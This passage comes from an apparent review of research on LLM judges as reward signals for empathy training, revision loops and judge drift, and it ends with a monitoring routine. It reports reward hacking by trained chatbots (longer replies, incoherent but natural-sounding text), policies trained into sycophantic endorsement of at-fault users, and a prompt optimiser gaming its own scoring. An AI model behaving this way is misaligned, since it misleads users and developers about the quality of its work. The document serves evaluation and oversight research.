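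In a blind study, 68 participants also found PERM's replies more empathetic than the untrained model's in 62.5% of comparisons on ordinary conversations and 68.8% on EQ-Bench 3 scenarios. Against the model trained with a general reward, PERM won 66.7% of empathy comparisons on EQ-Bench 3 but only 50.0% on ordinary conversations. The margins of error are about ten percentage points, so the study supports an improvement over the untrained model but leaves open whether an empathy reward beats a general one in everyday conversation.

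Echo-N1 is a companion chatbot from the company NatureSelect, built on Qwen3-32B. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained their own judges for it, including one that decides whether a reply is more empathetic than a reference reply. This judge's training reward was a score for its reasoning multiplied by a score of 1 or 0 for its final verdict. When they rewarded the verdict alone, the reward quickly levelled off and accuracy on held-out examples then fell. The judge had learned to rely on features of style and to give fragile reasoning. With both scores in the reward, held-out accuracy kept improving.

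The chatbot itself exploited a different judge, WorldPM, a reward model that gives a number without any reasoning. WorldPM identified the better reply in 98.0% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for the team's judge, although the team counted its own judge as correct only if it chose the better reply with the pair shown in both orders. WorldPM was also more accurate on unfamiliar material. But when the chatbot trained against WorldPM, its replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps. The good replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer, and it had learned to favour length too strongly. With the team's own judge, the reward rose steadily without this jump.

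Two changes delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it. Scoring each reply against a reference, instead of on its own, delayed it from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. A reward of 1 or 0 also worked better than the estimated probability that the reply beat the reference, perhaps because the policy gets no extra reward for raising the score of a reply that already wins.

A judge of how human a reply sounds failed in a similar way. One version, given only the reply, reached 90.8% accuracy, slightly better than a version that was also given the conversation. During training, however, the chatbot learned to get high scores from it with natural-sounding replies that made little sense in context, because the judge couldn't check them against the conversation.

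The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none for the original Qwen model. But its score on a private test of memory, common sense and consistency fell from 45.5 to 34.6. Most of that loss came from training on example conversations, and the later reinforcement learning recovered some of it. The empathy results are also not fully independent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the reference replies for training and served as the main judge of the simulated conversations.

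### Validation-seekers change the replies everyone gets

In RLVER, 24.6% of the simulated users have the hidden goal of hearing that they did nothing wrong, although the variety of users was meant to protect against reward hacking. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy learns from such users by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in RLVER's environment and varying only their share (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%). A newer Qwen model played the users, and the policy could not see their hidden goals.

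The policy could learn to recognise validation-seekers and agree only with them, or it could agree more readily with everyone. Suppose that telling users they did nothing wrong raises a validation-seeker's final emotion score by 30 points and lowers anyone else's by 2. With 24.6% validation-seekers, agreeing with everyone raises the average score by 0.246 × 30 − 0.754 × 2 = 5.9 points, so a policy that can't tell the users apart will agree with all of them. With no validation-seekers, agreeing would lower the average by 2 points.

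Zhang and colleagues tested the trained policies on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault and half not. Two judge models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and where they agreed, the judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

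The untrained model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, the figure stayed between 34% and 36%. For every ten percentage points of validation-seekers added to training, the figure rose by 3.1 points with Qwen3.6 as the judge and 4.4 with Gemma-4. The increase was smaller with a third, more lenient judge, at about one point when posters asked for honesty.

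Asking for honesty did little to reduce the effect of training. In one version of the test, the poster asked the model to say directly if they were in the wrong. Averaged over the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers, training raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11.1 points with this request and 12.7 points without it. The request therefore reduced the increase by about 13% (95% interval −18% to 34%), and may not have reduced it at all. The untrained model had barely responded to such requests either.

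### Discrimination and threshold

A policy might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at recognising fault, or because it now needs less reason to endorse anyone. Signal-detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the policy endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

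discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means the policy treats the two groups more differently. A lower c means it endorses people in either group more readily. For the untrained model, H is 61% and F is 34%, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07.

According to Qwen3.6's labels, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Applying those changes to the untrained model gives:

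| | Untrained model | With 50% validation-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Not-at-fault posters endorsed | 61% | 79% |
| At-fault posters endorsed | 34% | 50% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.07 | −0.39 |

The policy still distinguishes the two groups at least as well as before, but it now endorses about half of the people who were at fault. With Gemma-4's labels, the threshold fell more, by 0.69, and the change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero. The developer therefore has to change how readily the policy endorses people. Teaching it to recognise fault wouldn't fix the problem, because it can still do that.

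The problem remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with an ordinary judge's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. The judge was not given the user's hidden goal, and its rubric did not mention agreement. Even so, increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% raised endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion score. The conversations still showed how pleased the simulated users were, and the judge's ratings correlated at 0.76 with their emotion scores. A developer who scores whole conversations for empathy could easily make the same mistake.

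The policy had little chance to learn when to disagree, because a user's first message was a poor guide to what the user wanted and the policy rarely wrote a challenging reply. If every conversation in a GRPO group endorses the user, none gets a higher reward for honesty. During training, the rate at which the policy endorsed users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

When users stated their goals during training, the policy mostly learned to tell users with different goals apart. It endorsed at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than the untrained model did. Its endorsements still didn't match fault any more closely than the untrained model's. Most real users wouldn't state that they were seeking validation.

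### What standard tests missed

EQ-Bench 3 did not detect the change. The untrained model scored 50.3 and the 15 trained policies scored between 48 and 58, but the scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. Repeated training runs differed by about four points in either direction, more than any difference between the groups. RLVER's gain of 1.7 points in the comparison with PERM would be within that range. The same untrained Qwen model also had scores about ten points apart in the two studies, so EQ-Bench 3 results from different set-ups are hard to compare.

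The Qwen policies' scores on a common sycophancy test changed by no more than about 4 points, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. Scores on a test of emotional validation did not rise either, because warm replies counted as validating even when they named the poster's fault. To detect the rise in endorsement, a developer has to score replies to at-fault and not-at-fault posters separately and include some posters who ask for honesty.

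Published models show a similar pattern. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable empathy-trained models endorsed them more often than the original versions did. The rate rose by only 3 to 6 points for one RLVER model, but from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, and only one clearly did. The empathy-trained models also differ from their originals in several ways, so the comparison can't show what caused the increases.

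The controlled experiment is much stronger evidence, but it used simulated users and mainly one policy model. The Reddit verdicts are majority opinions, and some of the posters may not have been at fault. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising endorsement, but the results varied between runs. They suggest auditing the mix of users or adding some who reward being challenged, but they have not shown that this works.

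### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

Empathy training may make models too agreeable and lead them to make factual errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. GPT-4o first rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. The models then learned by imitating these replies, without any reward.

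The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap in error rates was 11.9 points when users mentioned that they were sad. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief, so the warm models were also more sycophantic.

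To test whether any further training would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations, but with cold, concise replies. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm also caused errors, though less consistently. The journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), has a more cautious title but reports the same main findings.

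*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* blames the training data instead. Its researchers assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. Averaging the three models' results gives these changes in accuracy:

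| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −13.3 points | −8.0 points |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions. They also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests but had only warm replies. After this training, Llama lost only one point in mathematics and none on misconceptions or general knowledge.

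The two studies used different controls:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Three, of about 8 billion parameters |
| Learning rate for open models | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Control | The same replies rewritten to be cold | The original replies |
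| Accuracy of the control | Little changed or better | Often lower |

Rewriting and retraining did not in themselves harm two large models trained on cold replies as a control. But in the control that used the original replies, the conversations harmed three small models even without added warmth. Smaller models, ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate could all have increased the damage from the data. The original ChatGPT replies may also have been worse than the rewritten ones. Training the same models on original, warm and cold replies would resolve much of the uncertainty about why the results differ.

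Other results in the second study suggest that warmth can indeed reduce accuracy. The warm system prompt from the first study lowered Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions from 55.0% to 42.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's by 2.4 points. Training data can't have caused these drops, because a system prompt doesn't retrain the model. But the effect depends on the task, since the same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%.

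Tone also mattered when the models were trained on examples that resembled the tests. One version of each model learned to reply warmly to everything, while another learned to be warm only when giving emotional support and direct, firm or professional elsewhere. On MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the selective version was more honest for all three models, by 7, 15 and 29 points. MASK has only 125 questions, so the smallest difference could be chance, but the larger two are probably due at least partly to tone.

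The second study provides less evidence about sycophancy because its original models already gave the sycophantic answer in about 94% to 96% of cases, which left little room for warm training to make them worse.

Neither of these training experiments used an empathy score as the reward. A smaller test by the second study's team did, training Qwen2.5-7B with PERM's published method and a different judge model. Empathy on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, and mathematics scores didn't change. General-knowledge accuracy fell from 35% to 29%, and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. The fall on MASK is only seven or eight answers, but the fall in general knowledge is about 30 answers out of 500. PERM's judge is instructed to consider accuracy when scoring quality, but the reward doesn't include a check against correct answers. The test had a single run and no comparison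 policy trained on the same conversations with a different reward, so it can't establish whether the empathy score caused the loss.

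## Feedback loops at run time and drift after deployment

A judge's scores can steer a system without training it, by prompting repeated revisions or triggering an action when they cross a limit. They can also guide evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring candidates and prompts a model for improved variants. The policy's parameters don't change, but the judge's errors can affect the result in every round, rather than only once as in one-shot selection.

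When a loop stops at a threshold score, random error alone can let through a reply that falls short. Suppose a service rewrites a reply until its empathy score reaches 4, but every draft deserves 3.5 and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each draft has about a 16% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. Scoring the passing draft again would catch 84% of these lucky passes, but it would not catch a draft that exploits a stable error in the judge.

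### Rewriting essays against a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed that a feedback loop can exploit such errors without any training. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave feedback and a score from 1 to 10, and the author revised the essay. Three people then scored each version with the same rubric.

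The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw only one essay at a time, stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came from the loop and not just from using GPT-3.5 as a judge. The inflation appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but the gap between judge and human scores was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores for its later versions rose.

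A developer can therefore reduce the risk by having the judge score each draft in a new conversation. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran six rounds of revision without a shared history and detected no moderate or large inflation specific to the judge. Their comparison with generic revision covered only 20 research proposals, so it could have missed smaller effects.

Pan, Jones and colleagues argue in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that tests on fixed datasets miss in-context reward hacking, because it arises only when a model's outputs feed back into its later inputs. In one of their experiments, rewriting tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic.

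### Eight versions of 748 tables

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested a revision loop on converting pictures of tables into HTML, a task with a checkable answer. Of the 748 tables, 476 came from company reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from a mixture of documents (OmniDocBench). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced a first version and seven revisions of each table. Before each revision, the same model, acting as judge, compared the latest version with the picture, scored it from 0 to 100 and listed errors.

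A separate program measured each version's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing its structure and contents with the correct HTML. Neither the writer nor the judge had access to the correct HTML or the accuracy figures.

| | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from first to last version | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that improved | 23.9% | 20.6% |
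| Tables that lost more than 0.10 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Change if a program always picked the most accurate version | +0.019 | +0.026 |
| Change if it picked the highest score, earliest version if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Change if it picked the highest score, latest version if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Ties among pairs of differing versions | 49.1% | 37.5% |

Average accuracy on FinTabNet fell from 0.792 to 0.772. The loop produced some better versions, but the judge mostly failed to identify them. About four-fifths of its scores were 95 or higher. Even when two versions differed in accuracy by at least 0.05, it gave them the same score 42.2% of the time on FinTabNet and 23.6% on OmniDocBench. Picking the earliest of the tied versions worked better on FinTabNet, largely because accuracy tended to fall with each round.

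Finer scores did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4, which rescored some of the FinTabNet versions, gave tied scores to only 12.7% of differing pairs, but its rankings were unrelated to accuracy. When Gemini compared two differing versions directly, it chose the more accurate one 48% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

A more cautious loop accepts a revision only if its score beats the current version's by some margin. On OmniDocBench, a margin of 20 points raised average accuracy by 0.012, though Kim chose that margin after seeing the results. On FinTabNet, no margin helped, and the loop avoided a loss only at margins where it rejected every revision.

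On 99 FinTabNet tables, a loop that only asked for an improved version lost as much accuracy on average as the loop that included the judge's criticism, so the criticism was not the main cause of the damage. Kim then repeated the simpler loop with an added instruction to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly showed a mistake. Severe losses fell from 17 tables to 4 on FinTabNet and from 6 to 2 on OmniDocBench, although the second difference could be chance. The model seems to rewrite correct content when asked to improve it. The instruction did not raise average accuracy, and in a smaller FinTabNet test it gave no protection once the judge's criticism was back in the prompt.

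### How far the table results apply to empathy

A program can measure the accuracy of every table, but checking a comparable empathy loop would require people to rate nearly 6,000 drafts. The table judge worked without a correct answer to compare against, as an empathy judge must. Ties near the top of the scale and unnecessary rewriting are not specific to tables, so a developer should expect both in a loop that revises replies. For instance, a policy asked to make the candid reply warmer might drop the sentence about other people's safety.

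The size of the loss measured on tables does not apply to the woman's message. Each table has one correct version in the dataset, but her message has many good answers, so a rewrite can differ from the first draft without being worse. Part of the measured loss also arose because the judge and the dataset follow different conventions. The judge often criticised how the dataset lays out section labels. A human reader might not mind that layout, but Kim did not have people rate the tables.

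The loop's effect also depended on the quality of the first version. In a test on 100 tables, it raised accuracy by 0.09 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer, whose first versions averaged 0.57, but lowered it by 0.06 with Kimi K2.6, which started at 0.86. A policy that already writes good replies is probably closer to Kimi K2.6's case.

### Searching against yes/no requirements

Feedback loops can work when the judge checks specific requirements. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had one model break each task into requirements such as "the chart has a title". GPT-4.1-nano wrote four candidate solutions, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, marked each requirement as met or not met and explained what was missing. A candidate's fitness was the share of requirements it met. The program kept the better half, had GPT-4.1-nano revise those candidates to improve them using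 the explanations, and repeated this for three rounds.

On DevAI, a set of software projects, the best first candidates met 48.5% of the requirements and the final ones met 61.9%. The best rival system met 39.9%. On the hard part of InfoBench, which tests complicated instructions, 95% of answers met every requirement, compared with 72% for a single attempt by GPT-4.1-nano.

The gains are less certain than these figures suggest. The share of DevAI projects solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, which corresponds to a drop from two of 55 projects to one. On two other benchmarks, the same judge guided the search and gave the final scores, so higher scores there may partly reflect that judge's biases. Zhao and colleagues report no human ratings of the results.

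Their search had three advantages over Kim's loop. The judge was a stronger model than the writer, the requirements were explicit, and the first attempts left more to fix. For the woman's message, a loop could check whether a reply mentions the danger to other drivers and whether the reply contradicts itself, but it would have much more trouble checking whether the reply is warm enough.

### A production loop that rewrote its own prompts

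Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes eleven evaluation failures from months of running loops that improve prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one, a loop was adjusting a prompt to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings, and the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers then contained no ratings, so the scoring program silently entered a 3 for every quality. The constant 3s had a lower average error than the original judge's scores (0.92 compared with 0.96), so the loop adopted the broken prompt.

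In another case, a judge favoured certain words, and the optimiser learned to add them to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Wahi now lets fixed checks overrule the judge. A program limits the size of each edit, confirms that the new prompt still produces valid output, and restores the old prompt if the measured pass rate falls. The optimiser never sees the held-out test cases. In about fifty rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The report comes from one practitioner, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, but it identifies errors in the surrounding software that a study of the judge alone would miss.

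### Three sources of drift

Judge drift occurs when a judge's scores agree less over time with the intended human standard. The provider may update the judge model. The incoming messages may change, as when a service for worried relatives starts to attract people in immediate danger. The policy may also start producing kinds of text on which nobody has tested the judge, often because the judge's scores rewarded them.

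A fixed set of replies with human ratings, called anchors, helps to separate these causes:

| What changed | Judge's scores on the anchors | Judge's agreement with people on new replies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model | Usually shift | May fall |
| The incoming messages | Stay the same | May fall, even for replies by the old policy |
| The policy | Stay the same | May fall for the new policy but not for the old one |

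A developer can tell the last two apart by running a saved copy of the old policy on some of the new messages, then having people and the judge rate both policies' replies.

### When the judge model is updated

Updates can change a judge in ways that an average doesn't show. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 with weak proposals but more lenient with strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal.

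These changes need different remedies. If only the level has shifted, the developer can recalibrate the scores against the anchors. If the order of the replies has changed more than it does between repeated runs of one version, old and new scores can't be mixed, so the developer must rescore the earlier replies or keep the old judge. If the new version gives nearly every reply the same score, the developer shouldn't adopt it. Zhang and Yang suggest a test of about 200 calls to distinguish these cases before adopting a new version. They then applied its thresholds to OpenAI's move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which made scores stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and the test correctly indicated that recalibration was needed.

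*LLM Judges as Raters* found that severity shifted in all five version changes it tested, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point essay scale. One provider also withdrew a judge during the study. Pinning a version (requesting a dated release by name) therefore prevents most silent changes but can't stop a provider from withdrawing a judge.

### When the messages change

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge model fixed while the material changes. The judges received streams of 500 shopping-chatbot turns that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. At scheduled points, an optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt using the human ratings up to that point.

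One method rewrote only the rubric. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, it gave these median results on one type of stream:

| Part of the stream | Average error | Compared with never changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the shift | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| Just after the shift | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| After the last rewrite | 0.52 | 25% lower |

The rewritten rubric briefly did worse than the original prompt, possibly because it had fitted the earlier material too closely. By the end, all twelve combinations of method and judge again had lower errors than the original prompt, but most by a smaller margin than before the shift.

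In a small test, rewriting the rubric whenever the average error over the last 20 ratings reached 0.4 gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for scheduled rewrites. A slower trigger, which averaged the last 50 ratings and had a limit of 0.6, gave 0.56. Kleinkop and colleagues assumed that an accurate human rating arrives immediately after every turn. If people rated only one reply in 50, a window of 20 ratings would cover 1,000 replies, so the trigger would react much later.

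### Repeated audits of business agents

A judge can run for a long time before anyone notices that it doesn't work. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe judges at Meta that check conversations between businesses' chatbots and their customers. They measure a judge by its net detection rate:

net detection rate = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

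The share of faulty responses that a judge flags, minus the share of sound responses that it flags, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If both shares stay constant, the change in how often the judge reports a fault equals the real change in how often the fault occurs, multiplied by this difference.

In one of the faults, the chatbot failed even though it had the information it needed. The judges had been in use for over a year when their first audit gave a net detection rate of −0.022 for this fault, no better than guessing. After further audits and revisions, the rate reached 0.550. At that rate, if the fault became ten percentage points less common, the judges would report a fall of 5.5 points. At the first audit's rate, they would have reported a slight rise for the same change.

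In this system, a person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the person and the judge disagree, a more experienced reviewer looks at both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. The team may then correct the label, clarify the guidelines or change the judge. After any change to the product, the guidelines or the model, the team has to measure the detection rate again.

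The audits can't show which part of the process caused the improvement, because the judges, guidelines and reviewers all changed together. In one continuous series, the results stayed flat for ten weeks after the early gains, and the judges lost about two-fifths of their improvement in detecting missing business information.

### A monitoring routine

A developer who runs a loop on empathy, coherence and tension scores can combine these methods, starting by pinning the judge's version and recording everything else that affects a score, including the prompt, the temperature and the program that extracts the number. If a score is missing or invalid, the loop should stop processing that item so that no default value enters the average.

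The second step is to collect about 200 anchor replies with human ratings. They should cover the whole scale and include replies near any threshold, warm replies with little substance, and replies that contradict themselves. The optimiser must never have access to them. The judge rescores them on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and whenever any part of the set-up changes.

A monitor with fewer anchors, rescored less often, is more likely to miss a change of model. In Li (2026), *Who Drifted*, a simulated service switched from one Gemini model to another, which moved average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five ordinary items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every twenty items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

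Anchors don't test how the judge scores new messages or new behaviour by the policy, so the third step is to have people rate fresh replies every month without seeing the judge's scores. Most of these replies should be a random sample, with some of the highest-scoring replies added and analysed separately. If the judge's typical error on a single reply is 0.85 after correcting for leniency, as it was for GPT-4o's empathy scores, the average error over 100 replies has a standard error of 0.085. A change in leniency then has to exceed about 0.26 to be three standard errors from zero, even if the earlier leniency is known exactly. With 400 replies, the threshold falls to about 0.13.

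### Setting the alarm limit

Suppose the judge's scores for the 200 anchors have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the developer treated each week's average as the average of a new random sample, its standard error would be 0.8 / √200, or about 0.057. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off when the average moved by about 0.17 or more.

That limit is wider than necessary, because the same replies come back every week. Most of the 0.8 reflects real differences between good and bad replies, and these cancel when the developer subtracts each anchor's old score from its new one. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores and both have the same standard deviation, the differences have a standard deviation of

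0.8 · √(2 · (1 − r))

With r = 0.9, this is 0.36. The standard error falls to 0.025 and the alarm limit to 0.08:

| Comparison | Standard error | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 new replies against a long-established average | 0.057 | 0.17 |
| 200 new replies against 200 different earlier ones | 0.080 | 0.24 |
| The same 200 anchors, scored twice (r = 0.9) | 0.025 | 0.08 |

Because of pairing, a check with only 20 essays caught four of the five version changes in *LLM Judges as Raters*, though detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. The developer can find the right standard deviation by scoring all the anchors twice before the service starts.

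The limit is three standard errors because a weekly check has many chances to raise a false alarm. With normal errors and independent checks, the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors would produce at least one false alarm in 93% of years, and a limit of three would do so in 13%. Li found that a common test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. Li's own method, which controls the error rate over the whole period, raised one in 3%.

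The average can stay the same while the judge scores weak replies lower and strong ones higher, as Gemma did. The developer should also check whether the anchors keep their order, how many cross the service's threshold and whether the scores have clustered at one value.

The rule for pausing the loop should be set before the loop starts, and a program should apply it without input from the judge. If an anchor check fails, the judge immediately rescores all the anchors, and a second failure pauses the loop. The loop also pauses if the judge's leniency, measured against fresh human ratings, changes by more than the set limit. During a pause, the service can go back to the last policy and prompt that people approved, send first drafts without revision, and pass risky conversations to a person. The loop restarts only after people have rated a new sample of replies and the judge's scores agree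 with theirs about as well as they did at the start.
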